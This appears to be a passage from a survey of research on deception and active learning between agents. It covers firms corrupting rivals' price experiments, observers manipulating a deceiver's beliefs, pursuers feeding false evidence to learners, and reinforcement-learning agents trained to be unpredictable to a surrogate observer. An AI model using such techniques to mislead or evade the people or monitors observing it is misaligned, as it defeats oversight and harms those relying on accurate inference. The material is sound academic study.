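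The vehicle's objective also leaves out the stopping rule, since it weights all evidence from the trip equally. Against a real sequential test, early evidence would matter most, because the observer might decide before the rest arrived.

It also isn't obvious that a vehicle deceives the test by copying the pattern exactly, since the test then correctly identifies the vehicle as following the pattern. The observer is misled only if it draws a false conclusion from this about what the vehicle is trying to do.

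### Choosing the test for the deceiver

So far the vehicle only imagines the test, which uses its velocity, something the actual observer can't see. In the second part of the model, the actual observer has agents on the vehicle's side who can find out which pattern the vehicle has in mind and replace it with another. The observer chooses the pattern first, and the vehicle, unaware of this, does its best against the imagined test. Zhou and colleagues call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds.

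The observer wants log L to be low, so that the vehicle behaves as if it had nothing to hide. If the observer sets f to zero, the two hypotheses are identical and the vehicle has no reason to nudge. Zhou and colleagues prove that this is at least a local optimum for the observer if λ is more than half its maximum. If λ is less than half its maximum, they calculate that the observer's score improves as the pattern grows from zero, even though the vehicle nudges more, so log L is a poor measure of what the observer wants.

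A vehicle that found its pattern replaced by nothing would probably become suspicious. Zhou and colleagues therefore penalise the observer for moving f away from its original value, here 1. They tried two forms of penalty, each with a low and a high weight, and solved for the best pattern by three numerical methods, which largely agreed:

| Penalty for changing the pattern | Expected log L, low weight | Expected log L, high weight |
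|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.04 | 2.17 |
| Logarithmic | 0.50 | 5.00 |

With the original pattern, the figure was 23.21. It is positive, unlike the figures in the earlier simulation, because this vehicle's nudges are closer to the pattern than to zero. When the observer repeated the trick, the vehicle behaved almost normally after two rounds.

The vehicle, the would-be deceiver, now has a false belief, because it thinks it is beating a test that its opponent has chosen for it. Zhou and colleagues note that repeated manipulation depends on the vehicle accepting each new pattern, which the model assumes. The size of the penalty represents the vehicle's suspicion, but the model does not include any reasoning by the vehicle about why its beliefs about the test keep changing.

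### Interfering with a rival's price experiments

A firm that doesn't know how demand responds to its price can find out by experiment. One method is to add a small regular wave to the price:

price = base price + a × sin(ωt)

The firm then raises its base price if its profit tends to be higher when the wave pushes its price up, and lowers it otherwise. Its rivals can do the same with waves of other frequencies. The effects of their waves on the firm's calculation cancel out over time, so on average each firm moves its base price in the direction that increases its own profit. Under suitable conditions, the prices settle close to a Nash equilibrium.

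*Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens if Firm 2 learns Firm 1's frequency and adds a copy of Firm 1's wave, multiplied by δ, to its own price. Whenever Firm 1 tries a slightly higher price, Firm 2 raises its price too, so Firm 1 loses fewer customers than it otherwise would. Firm 1 attributes the smaller loss to its own price.

In the averaged dynamics, which leave out the fast waves and keep only the slow movement of the base prices, the result is

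Firm 1's base price changes at rate k × (effect of its own price on its profit + δ × effect of Firm 2's price on Firm 1's profit)

Firm 2's base price changes at rate k × (effect of its own price on its profit)

where k is the speed of learning. Without deception, δ is zero. The deceiver learns its own slope correctly, while its victim climbs the wrong slope.

In Tang and colleagues' example, two firms share a fixed demand of 100 units, and each unit costs 30 to produce. Customers prefer Firm 1, so Firm 2's sales are 5 times the amount by which it undercuts Firm 1. The Nash prices are 43.3 for Firm 1 and 36.7 for Firm 2. At those prices, a small change in Firm 1's price does not affect its profit. But if δ is 0.5, raising the price by 1 seems to add 33 to its profit, so Firm 1 raises its price.

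Firm 2 doesn't need to know the demand curve to choose δ. It sets a profit target and keeps increasing δ while its profit is below the target. With a target of 1,000, δ settles at 0.793. The table adds some other values, calculated from the same formulas:

| δ | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 889 | 222 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 1,000 | 500 |
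| 0.75 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 889 | 889 |
| 0.793 | 58.3 | 44.1 | 828 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 2,000 |

Tang and colleagues call the new resting point a deceptive Nash equilibrium. It is an equilibrium of a different game, in which the profit Firm 1 thinks it is maximising replaces its true profit. In the real game, if Firm 2's price stayed at 44.1, Firm 1 could raise its profit from 828 to about 1,457 by cutting its own price from 58.3 to 47.1. Firm 1 doesn't discover this because Firm 2's price moves every time Firm 1 tests a change.

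As long as δ is below 0.75, both firms earn more than they would without the deception. Tang and colleagues call this benevolent deception, but customers pay more. At δ = 0.5, they pay 4,500 in total for the same 100 units, compared with 4,111 at the Nash prices. If the firms deceive each other, with profit targets of 1,200 and 1,800, both reach their targets. The prices rise to about 70 and 56, and the outcome looks much like collusion.

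The deceiver's profit in this market can realistically reach at most 2,000. At that point Firm 1's price is so high that it sells nothing, and it would presumably notice that something was wrong. Tang and colleagues conclude that the deceiver can reach any profit target, although the system becomes more fragile as δ approaches 1.5. But their formulas give profits above 2,000 only by having Firm 2 sell more than the 100 units that customers want and Firm 1 sell a negative amount.

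The effect also shrinks if the deceiver's copy of the wave is out of step, and it vanishes when the copy is off by a quarter of a cycle. A game is immune to this kind of deception if the deceiver's action has no effect on the victim's payoff wherever the victim's own slope is zero, because the extra term then doesn't change where the victim settles. The two-firm market is never immune in this way, whatever the costs or demand.

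### When only part of the experiment leaks

A regular wave is easy to copy, since anyone who knows its frequency can predict it. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, October 2026) shows that experimenting at random instead doesn't protect a firm if some information about each experiment leaks out before its rival acts.

The players use bandit learning, in which a player sees only the payoff of the action it took. In every round, each player changes its action by a small step in a random direction, observes its payoff, and uses the result to estimate which way to move. The deceiver also receives a signal about its victim's current step, which may be noisy and may not arrive in some rounds. The deceiver multiplies this signal by a gain c and adds the result to its own step.

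If each action is a single number, the victim's average estimate of its slope becomes

effect of its own action on its cost + c × Γ × effect of the deceiver's action on the victim's cost

plus a small error that is there without deception too. Γ measures how closely the signal follows the victim's step on average. Noise that has nothing to do with the step averages out. A perfect signal that arrives in three rounds out of four gives a Γ of 0.75, so it has the same average effect as one that always arrives but is only three quarters as strong.

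Tang and colleagues tested this with two players who each divide their demand between two shared resources. Each player's cost rises when the other uses the same resources. The deceiver received a noisy signal in 75 percent of the rounds and used a gain of 0.8. The victim reduced its total demand from about 2.67 to 1.92, while the deceiver increased its own from 3.67 to about 4.02 and lowered its cost by about 1.15.

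The deception moves the equilibrium only if the leak is correlated with the victim's step and the deceiver's action affects the victim's cost. For a small gain to benefit the deceiver, the victim's action must also affect the deceiver's cost. The victim may not notice the deception, because learning converges at the same rate as without it, apart from a constant factor.

Partial secrecy is a weak defence for a learner that wants to keep its experiments private. If secrecy halves the correlation, the deceiver can double the gain and produce the same average shift. However, a larger gain requires the deceiver to make bigger and noisier moves, which leave it less room to choose its actions.

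The learner needs to prevent its rival's current action from depending on its own current step. It does no harm if the rival finds out about a step one round late, because steps in different rounds are independent. Tang and colleagues tried this delay and two defences that the learner can use after a leak: reversing the direction of its step with probability one half, or drawing a new step. In all three cases, the players returned to near the ordinary Nash equilibrium. The learner can use either of the last two defences without knowing whether anyone is trying to deceive it, but only if it can still change its step after the leak and keep the change secret until its rival has acted.

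## Active learning about other agents, and how it differs from deception

An agent learns actively about another agent when it chooses its actions partly for what the other's response will reveal. Drivers do this when they edge towards the next lane to see whether the car beside them slows down. A passive learner acts only to do its task, and learns from whatever it happens to see.

Active learning seems to reverse deception, because the agent acts to improve its own beliefs about another agent instead of manipulating the other agent's beliefs. The same mathematics covers both up to a point, but it stops working when the other agent knows it is being tested and can choose its response accordingly.

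### Actions with two purposes

In control engineering, dual control refers to actions that steer a system and also yield information about it. The idea goes back to *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960). *On a class of dual control learning systems* (Feldbaum, 1964) describes a controller that combines trial actions, which help it learn how a machine responds, with actions that bring the machine to the required state.

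Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, distinguished accidental learning, a by-product of past actions, from deliberate learning, in which the controller probes the system. Probing makes the current action worse at its task in order to improve later ones, so a controller can do too much of it. Probing is pointless if the controller knows exactly how a linear system responds and is unsure only of the system's current state, because no action will reduce that uncertainty faster. If the controller doesn't know how strongly the system responds, a larger action gives it a more accurate estimate of the response.

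Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, worked out a two-period example in which a controller can push against a system's drift away from its target. In one version, the controller does not know whether a push moves the system up or down, so its best estimate of the effect is zero. Four of the five approximate methods they tried therefore made no push in the first period and learned nothing, which left no reason to push in the second. The expected cost was 24.10. The best first push was 1.67, which lowers the expected cost to 17.60 because it gives the controller some evidence of which way the system responds before the second push.

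More often, uncertainty makes a weaker push the better choice, because a strong push with an uncertain effect can send the system far off target. In five of the seven cases, the best first push was weaker than the one a controller would choose if it treated its estimate as exact.

In this example, information is useful to the controller only because it reduces later cost. For longer problems, that reduction is usually impossible to compute exactly, because the plan has to cover everything the controller might observe. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) adds that exploration needs special care when the controller can't go back to a known state and start again. A common shortcut is to add a term to the objective that rewards information.

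### Testing another agent

A learner can save time when learning about another agent by assuming that the agent has one of a few known types. In this literature, a type is a complete description of how an agent behaves. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes how the learner updates its beliefs about the type as it watches the agent. The learner can also choose actions that different types would respond to differently.

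Testing another agent differs from testing most machines because the agent may retaliate. Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect in each of 100 rounds. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The partner is either forgiving and always cooperates, or unforgiving and cooperates until the first betrayal, then always defects. A player who cooperates until the last round and then defects earns 302 points against either type. A player who defects in the first round as a test learns the partner's type. By continuing to defect, that player earns 500 points against the forgiving type but only 104 against the unforgiving one. The test is therefore worthwhile only if the unforgiving type is less likely. Albrecht and Stone point out that agents that explore by occasionally acting at random ignore this risk. A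 planner can include the effect on later play when it estimates a test's value.

Their survey also covers plan recognition, the task of inferring an agent's goals from its actions. The vast majority of plan recognition methods are "keyhole" methods, which assume that the agent doesn't know anyone is modelling it.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, applied active learning to self-driving cars in a simulator. The car had to estimate whether a human driver was paying attention, and to find out it could nudge into the driver's lane, brake in front of them or inch into an intersection. It had one model of an attentive driver and another of a distracted driver, who cares less about avoiding collisions. Before each move, the car predicted how each type of driver would react, and it favoured moves that would draw different reactions.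 Its reward was the drop in its uncertainty plus a weight, λ, times a reward for driving well.

Eight volunteers drove alongside the probing car, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car identified both attentive and distracted drivers better than a car that only observed. When the driver was distracted, it also made the safer move of returning to its own lane or letting the driver through the intersection.

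This behaviour gives an attentive driver a reason to seem distracted. If they knew how the car worked, they could ignore the nudge, hold their speed and keep the lane to themselves. The study couldn't show whether people would do this, because the experimenters told the volunteers which kind of driver to be. Sadigh and colleagues assumed that a driver's state doesn't change, although they noted that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) also uses an unchanging model of the human driver and suggests relaxing that assumption.

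### A measure of information that fits many learners

Designers of such systems have usually derived a new measure of information for each kind of model. In *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Palafox and colleagues derive a single measure for any system in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action, some unknown parameters and added noise. The unknown parameters can describe how another agent behaves.

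The learner in their experiments repeats four steps:

1. It plans a sequence of actions and carries out the first.
2. It compares what it then observes with what its current estimate of the parameters predicted.
3. It shifts the estimate to reduce the error. The shift is larger if the estimate was uncertain and smaller if the observation is noisy.
4. It lowers its stated uncertainty by an amount that depends on how sensitive the observation was to the parameters.

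Steps 2 to 4 make up an extended Kalman filter, a standard method that approximates Bayes' rule by treating curved relationships as straight lines over short distances.

In the planning step, the learner minimises

total cost = task cost − λ × expected information

The learner is passive when λ, the weight on information, is zero. Sadigh and colleagues use λ to weight the task instead. To calculate the expected information, the learner must predict how its own belief will change. It doesn't know the true parameters, so it uses its current estimate.

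The mutual information between a learner's future beliefs and its future observations is a flawed objective for the learner to maximise, because it ignores the order of events. Suppose an agent watches two tosses of a fair coin and writes down the first result before the second toss. Its notes match the first toss, so the mutual information between notes and tosses is one bit, but the notes don't help it predict either toss. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, measures only how much the notes made so far reduce the uncertainty about the next toss, which in this case is zero.

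Palafox and colleagues use directed information in their cost function. For each future step, they take the uncertainty about the next observation, given what the learner will have seen and done by then, and subtract the uncertainty that would remain if the learner also knew the parameters. The difference is how much the observation can reveal about the parameters.

They prove that this reduces to the usual mutual-information measure under four conditions:

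- The learner observes the state exactly.
- Its belief about the parameters is a normal distribution.
- While planning ahead, it treats this belief as fixed.
- It approximates the effect of the parameters by a straight line around its current estimate.

The expected information is then

½ × sum over steps of log[det(FΣFᵀ + P) / det(P)]

where F is the sensitivity of the next state to the parameters, Σ the learner's current uncertainty about them, and P the size of the noise. The determinant, det, extends the idea of variance to several dimensions. With one parameter and one measurement, each term is ½ log(1 + F²Σ/P).

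### A worked example

Let θ measure how much more keenly a pursuer reacts than the average pursuer. An evader sidesteps by u and subtracts the average pursuer's response from what it sees, which leaves

y = uθ + noise

The noise has a variance of 1, and before the test the evader's belief about θ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The sensitivity F is just u, so the information is ½ log(1 + u²). The variance that remains is 1/(1 + u²). With natural logarithms, this gives:

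| Sidestep (u) | Information | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.1 |

The information gained from a single observation is half the logarithm of the ratio of the old variance to the new one. An evader that maximises this information therefore reduces its uncertainty as much as one observation allows.

Suppose the evader loses u² of ground when it makes a sidestep of u. It then minimises u² − (λ/2) log(1 + u²). If λ is 2 or less, the best sidestep is zero, so the evader doesn't test the pursuer. If λ is greater than 2, the best sidestep satisfies 1 + u² = λ/2, which gives u = 1 when λ is 4 and u = 3 when λ is 20.

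The third condition, a fixed belief, makes the formula overstate what repeated tests reveal. Two sidesteps of size 1 score about 0.35 each and 0.69 together, but the evader learns less from the second than from the first, and the true total is 0.55. If the pursuer had two unknown parameters, testing one of them twice would score the same as testing each once, although testing each once reveals more. Replanning after every observation helps, because the updated uncertainty then gives a higher score to testing whichever parameter the evader has not yet tested.

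### Learning how a pursuer chases

Palafox and colleagues tested their method on two single-agent systems and two pursuit games. In both games, the evader tries to keep its distance while learning what the pursuer is trying to minimise.

In the first game, both players move in a two-dimensional plane by controlling their acceleration, and the pursuer follows a linear rule that balances closing in on the evader against effort. The evader knows the form of the rule but not the two tables of weights that determine it. Doubling all the weights would leave the pursuer's behaviour unchanged, so the evader can learn only their relative sizes.

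The pursuer in the second game steers more like a car, with a heading and a speed. At each moment, it plans a few steps ahead to minimise

w × (squared distance to the evader) + (control effort)

The evader has to learn the pursuer's w. A pursuer with a high w chases hard, and one with a low w saves its energy. To predict the pursuer's next move, the evader solves the pursuer's planning problem as part of solving its own.

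In both games, an evader that put more weight on information made more accurate estimates and predicted new situations better than one that learned passively or acted randomly. In the second game, passive learning worked better than random actions. Palafox and colleagues suggest that in some settings an agent encounters informative situations anyway while doing its task. For example, an evader that flees sensibly may make its pursuer show how hard it is willing to chase.

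These results measure how well the evader learned, not whether the knowledge helped it get away. The evader's model also had the right form in every test, so it only had to learn the parameters.

### Reversing the sign

An agent with something to hide can use the same formula with the sign of the information term reversed. Suppose a pilot is demonstrating a new aircraft, and θ is how sharply it responds to the controls. A rival can see how far the control surfaces move, u, and measures the turn, y = uθ + noise. The best display needs u = 3, and any other value incurs a penalty of (u − 3)². The pilot adds the information term to this penalty and minimises (u − 3)² + (λ/2) log(1 + u²).

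| Weight on hiding (λ) | Control movement (u) | Cost to the display | Rival's remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

Researchers have studied both versions with a related quantity, Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the data depend on the unknown parameter. In the example it is u². In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied a leader who learns a follower's costs by choosing actions with high Fisher information. In *Fisher Information Approach for Masking the Sensing Plan* (2024), a radar controller accepts higher operating costs to lower the Fisher information available to an adversary. *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses a similar measure to find behaviour that reveals as little as possible at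 each step.

### Why deception needs more than a change of sign

Palafox and colleagues draw their own line between the two subjects. Work on deception, they write, is about "controlling what others learn about the ego agent", meaning the agent that does the planning. Their own work asks "how the ego agent can actively learn about others". The table sets out the differences:

| | Active learning | Deception |
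|---|---|---|
| Who is uncertain | The agent that plans | The observer |
| Who controls the signal | The learner chooses the test, and the other agent chooses the response | The deceiver, at least in part |
| What the other side does | Usually responds by a fixed rule | Draws a conclusion and acts on it, perhaps expecting deception |
| What information is for | Better decisions by the learner, though many models reward it directly | Changing what the observer does |

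The first row matters because a pilot who knows θ can reveal it through the choice of u, while a learner who doesn't know θ can't. Suppose half of all aircraft are agile and half are sluggish, and only the pilots of agile ones try to hide their type. If they fly with u = 1 and the others with u = 3, the rival can tell them apart before measuring a single turn. The formula ½ log(1 + u²) leaves this out because it treats u as unrelated to θ. To hide θ, both kinds of pilot have to behave alike, as the fast and slow attackers did in the turret game.

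Hiding also differs from misleading, because the pilot who hides can at most leave the rival's belief where it started. A deceiver may want to change an observer's belief, and sometimes does so by giving the observer more information. The prosecutor in *Bayesian Persuasion* got convictions by commissioning an investigation that made the judge better informed. The prosecutor would not have investigated under an objective that penalised giving the judge information.

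The kind of problem an agent has to solve depends on how the other side reacts. If the pursuer follows a fixed rule, the evader faces an ordinary planning problem and can work out the value of a test from its model of that rule. Deception is also an ordinary planning problem if the observer infers by a fixed rule, as in the early work on deceptive routes. But if the observer expects deception, the deceiver has to find an equilibrium.

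The two subjects are less distinct in the last row of the table. In the original form of dual control, information is useful only because it improves control, just as a false belief is useful to a deceiver because of what the observer will do with it. Rewarding information directly is a shortcut, and some planners of deceptive routes take a similar shortcut by scoring the observer's beliefs instead of results.

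### If the pursuer misleads

Palafox and colleagues' distinction suits their experiments because neither pursuer considers what the evader is learning, and each chases according to its own cost function. If a pursuer began choosing its responses to influence the evader's estimate, the evader would be both an active learner and the target of deception.

In the worked example, suppose the pursuer is keener than average, with θ = 1, but responds as though θ were −1. It hopes that the evader will relax and give it a chance to sprint. The filter combines the false responses with the evader's initial belief as if they were honest:

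| Sidestep (u) | Average estimate, honest pursuer | Average estimate, pretending pursuer | Evader's stated standard deviation | Distance from the false estimate to the truth, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.32 | 6 |

The harder the evader tests this pursuer, the more confident the evader becomes in a wrong answer. The filter uses the sidestep and the noise to calculate how much the evader's stated uncertainty falls, so the reduction is the same whether or not the pursuer responds honestly. The information term therefore rewards the evader as much for false evidence as for true evidence. With λ at 20, the evader gives up 9 units of ground to collect false evidence.

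The evader is unlikely to notice the pretence from the data. It expects responses to a sidestep of 3 to vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 3.2, and the pretending pursuer's average response of −3 is less than one standard deviation from zero.

The model allows the parameters to drift over time, so an evader could gradually correct its estimate once the pursuer stopped pretending. But it assumes the drift doesn't depend on the state or the evader's actions. A pursuer that waits until the evader is close and then sprints breaks this assumption. To pretend, the pursuer also has to chase less well than it could until it sprints.

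The guarantees for learning leaders have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues prove that their leader's estimate converges to the follower's true costs, but they assume that the follower always responds by the same probabilistic rule, under which costlier responses are less likely. If the follower consistently behaves as if it had different costs, the leader will learn those false costs.

Suppose a seller experiments with prices on a regular buyer who values the product at 10. If the buyer refuses every price above 6, it looks the same to the seller as a buyer who values the product at 6. The seller experiments for 10 rounds and then charges 6 for the next 90. The buyer gives up less than 40 by refusing good offers and gains 360 afterwards. If the buyer had responded honestly, the seller would have learned to charge almost 10, and the buyer would have gained almost nothing in those 90 rounds.

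*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies followers who imitate another type in this way. In its model, the leader commits beforehand to how it will treat each type, so it can account for imitation when choosing a policy. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) lets the follower invent any payoffs, and proves that the follower can always compute the most profitable ones efficiently. If the product costs 2 to make, the buyer's best plan is to pretend to value it at just over 2.

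A learner can also plan for false evidence. The robot in *Deception Game* (2023) trains against an adversary and treats its own changing beliefs as part of the situation, along with the agents' positions. It can therefore account for how its beliefs might change before it relies on them for safety.

### Opponents who learn from the test

An opponent can spoil an experiment without misleading anyone, simply by learning from it. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, study a player who tries a strategy in practice games, then stops practicing and either uses it in the next game or gives up on it. The opponent also learns about its own weakness from each practice game. The player wants a strategy that will still work after the opponent's latest adjustment, but no practice result can confirm that it will.

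If the player's rule for ending practice uses only results that both sides have seen, the opponent can, in the worst case, tell when practice is over and repair its weakness just before the game that counts. Lyu and Xu prove that no such rule can reliably select a strategy that works while rarely selecting one that has stopped working. The player has to make its stopping time partly random and keep the random part secret.

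Even then, the chance of selecting the strategy after any particular game can't exceed the error rate the player will tolerate, because the opponent may have made its repair at that point. If the player tolerates a 5 percent error rate and wants to succeed 95 percent of the time, it needs at least 19 possible stopping points. Lyu and Xu's method draws a secret threshold at the start and selects the strategy once the evidence reaches it.

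The number of practice games needed is inversely proportional to the tolerated error, so cutting the error from 5 percent to 1 percent takes five times as many games. It would take only about one and a half times as many if the player knew that the opponent never changed. The strategy's advantage also has to last through all of these games, and if the opponent learns too quickly, no method of testing is good enough.

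A deceiver may need to experiment too, because it has to know how its opponent learns. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) considers a deceiver who knows only that its opponent uses one of several learning rules, each of which responds to how often the deceiver took each action in the last m rounds. If the rules are deterministic, the deceiver can rule out at least one by playing a sequence of actions to which two of them respond differently. The number of rounds needed to find the true rule is at most proportional to m times the number of candidates. The deceiver then plays the most profitable sequence against that rule.

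If the rules involve chance, the deceiver may have to repeat a sequence many times before it can rule anything out. It then faces the same trade-off as a dual controller, since it could have used each round of identifying the opponent to exploit its best guess instead. The method uses bandit algorithms to balance the two. The method also relies on the opponent keeping to one rule throughout, as the evader relies on the pursuer to do.

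## Contests in which each side both hides and infers

In most of the models so far, only one side had something to hide, but sometimes both do. For example, a pursuer that pretends to be slow may be unsure where the evader is, and the evader may want to conceal its position. Each player then has to learn about the other while revealing as little as possible, often while doing another task. Such games are usually too large to solve exactly, so most of the evidence about them comes from simulations.

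### Drones that see only what is ahead of them

*Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (Krusniak, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulates games of tag between two drones whose cameras point in the direction of flight. A drone sees its opponent clearly within its camera's field of view, and its readings get noisier the further the opponent is outside that field. To look behind, it has to turn round, which may mean flying towards its pursuer.

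Suppose the pursuer is equally likely to start east or west of the evader. The evader would end up 10 units away if it fled in the right direction and 2 units away if it fled in the wrong one, so guessing gives it 6 on average. A quick look always shows the right direction but reduces the final distance by 1 unit, so looking first gives it 9. A passive planner fixes the rest of its route in advance using only what it has already seen, so it expects a look to lose 1 unit and gain nothing. An active planner can make the rest of its route depend on what the look shows. Neither gets a separate reward for information, unlike many of the active learners described earlier, so the active planner looks only when it expects to gain distance by doing so.

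Planning against an opponent who does the same brings back Harsanyi's regress. The pursuer's next move depends on what it has seen, which the evader doesn't know, and on what it thinks the evader has seen. Krusniak and colleagues' answer resembles Harsanyi's shared lottery. Each drone keeps a large set of imagined games, and each imagined game records where both drones are and what each of them has seen. At every step, the drone does the following:

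1. It looks for a pair of rules, one per drone, that turn a drone's recent observations into its next move. It adjusts both rules by gradient descent until neither drone can lower its cost.
2. It applies its own rule to what it has really seen, and moves.
3. It moves every imagined game forward one step under the same rules.

The rules cover everything either drone might have seen, so the last step doesn't need their real observations. Two drones that start from the same odds and find the same rules will therefore keep the same set of imagined games, and neither needs a separate model of the other's beliefs. In practice, each drone also adjusts about a tenth of its imagined games to fit what it has really seen. This keeps the set realistic but makes the model of the opponent slightly less accurate.

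Krusniak and colleagues compared active and passive planners in four settings. Besides tag, they used a chain of two pursuers and two evaders, in which each evader flees from a different pursuer than the one chasing it, and a hide-and-seek game with obstacles that block the view. In the fourth setting, a new warehouse robot wants to reach a pick-up point while avoiding an older robot that always heads for the nearest one. The new robot gets accurate readings of the older one's position only near a station. Each average comes from 20 trials, or 70 for the warehouse, and lower costs are better:

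| Setting | Who plans actively | Pursuer's cost | Evader's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Neither | 12.58 | −12.58 |
| Tag | Pursuer | 9.97 | −9.97 |
| Tag | Evader | 13.97 | −13.97 |
| Tag | Both | 12.98 | −12.98 |
| Chain | Neither | 17.68 | −25.91 |
| Chain | Pursuers | 16.79 | −25.12 |
| Chain | Evaders | 15.79 | −27.48 |
| Chain | Both | 15.71 | −27.29 |
| Hide-and-seek | Neither | 19.62 | −19.62 |
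| Hide-and-seek | Pursuer | 17.93 | −17.93 |
| Hide-and-seek | Evader | 18.91 | −18.91 |
| Hide-and-seek | Both | 16.75 | −16.75 |
| Warehouse | Neither | −5.12 (older robot) | −0.02 (new robot) |
| Warehouse | New robot | −5.21 (older robot) | −1.76 (new robot) |

Active planning helped in every case except that of the evader in hide-and-seek, which did slightly worse with it against either kind of pursuer. Krusniak and colleagues suggest that good hiding requires a longer memory than the six observations their planner keeps. The result may also be chance, because the evader's losses of 0.71 and 1.18 are smaller than the standard error of about 1.8 for such a difference. In the chain, active evaders lowered the pursuers' costs as well as their own. This is possible because the game isn't zero-sum, and an evader can get away from one drone while letting another come closer.

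Krusniak and colleagues report that several of the gains are statistically significant, particularly in tag and the warehouse. Assuming the trials are independent, the warehouse gain is about 2.7 standard errors and the largest gain in tag is about 1.8. The warehouse gain is therefore the clearest result, but it concerns learning rather than concealment, because the older robot there hides nothing.

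The method also rules out mixed strategies. Krusniak and colleagues say that randomising often helps only a little, but it was essential to the defender with three units, whose deception worked only at the right frequency. They concede in their conclusion that being able to add uncertainty deliberately matters a good deal when opponents are gathering information.

Even a fully rational drone can be wrong about its opponent's strategy, because these games can have several equilibria. In one failed run, the pursuer had found an equilibrium in which the evader turns right at the boundary, but the evader was following another in which it turns left, so the pursuer based its chase on a wrong prediction. The comparisons in the table assume that both players find the same equilibrium. In a separate test, Krusniak and colleagues had each drone compute several equilibria and divide its imagined games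 among them, which improved both drones' performance. When the drones computed too few equilibria, the evader had the advantage.

### A board game about finding the king

In the drone contest, information is only a means to catching or escaping the opponent. *InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026) presents a game whose only aims are gaining and hiding information. The game uses a chessboard and chess pieces but has no captures. Each king starts on one of four squares, chosen at random, and every piece moves one square in any direction. Each piece reveals the surrounding squares to its player, rooks and bishops also reveal squares along their usual lines, and pawns block the opponent's view. On each of 25 turns, a player moves a piece, moves its king, and then divides a probability of 1 among the squares where the enemy king might be. The player's score for the turn is the probability it gave to the correct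 square, so the maximum total is 25.

Murphy chose this scoring rule partly for the convenience of human players, because naming one square earns as much on average as spreading the probability over several. This is true only if the candidate squares are equally likely. If a player thinks the king is on one square with probability 0.6 and on another with probability 0.4, reporting those beliefs earns an expected 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points, while putting all the probability on the likelier square earns 0.6, so an agent that reports its true beliefs scores lower on average.

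Murphy built five agents by hand and trained a sixth:

| Agent | How it moves its pieces | How it moves its king | How it guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | At random | Evenly over unseen squares |
| VisMax | To see as many new squares as possible | At random | Evenly over unseen squares |
| BeliefMax | To gain as much information as possible | At random | With a learned model |
| HidingVisMax | Like VisMax | To the square the opponent is least likely to see | Evenly over unseen squares |
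| HidingBeliefMax | Like BeliefMax | Like HidingVisMax | With a learned model |
| Learned agent | By trial and error | By trial and error | With the same learned model |

A move that reveals more squares can provide less information. Suppose the enemy king was in view last turn and must now be on one of four nearby squares, all equally likely, so the player's uncertainty is 2 bits. The player learns nothing about the king from a move that uncovers six distant squares. A move that uncovers two of the four candidates reveals the king half the time, and otherwise leaves two squares, or 1 bit. The expected uncertainty falls to 0.5 bits, so the information gain is 1.5 bits. BeliefMax would choose the second move, while VisMax would choose the first because it treats all unseen squares alike.

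Over hundreds of matches, agents with the learned model of the enemy king scored more than those without it, and agents that hid their own king reduced their opponents' scores. HidingBeliefMax, which does both, was the best of the handmade agents.

The learned agent beat all five. It was trained on 45,000 games against a mixture of these agents and copies of itself, with a reward for outscoring the opponent. Since it guesses with the same model as BeliefMax, its advantage must come from how it moves. Its toughest opponent was BeliefMax, whose king moves at random, rather than HidingBeliefMax, whose king always goes to the least visible square. Murphy presumes that hiding this way makes the king more predictable, and that the learned agent learned to exploit this.

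Late in games against the learned agent, opponents' predictions about whether and where they would see its king became less accurate. Murphy takes this as a sign that the agent moves contrary to the predictions of the opponents' model. That model was trained on 10,000 games in which every king moved at random, so its predictions were wrong for a king that did not move at random. An opponent trained on games against this particular agent might not make the same mistake, but the study didn't include one.

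### Training an agent to be hard to predict

InfoChess rewards an agent directly for hiding its king. Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, reward agents for being hard to predict while they do something else. After each training run, a simple program called a surrogate studies some of the agent's moves and tries to predict the rest. The surrogate stands in for an opponent who might study the agent. The agent's reward at the end of the run is

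[(1 − λ) × result + λ × (1 − 2 × surrogate's accuracy)] × steps left

where the result is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and λ is the weight on being unpredictable.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the time limit is 100 steps. If an agent reaches its goal in 20 steps and the surrogate predicts 60 percent of its moves, the agent earns (0.5 − 0.1) × 80 = 32. If the agent takes a detour and arrives in 40 steps, but the surrogate predicts only 30 percent of its moves, it earns more, (0.5 + 0.2) × 60 = 42.

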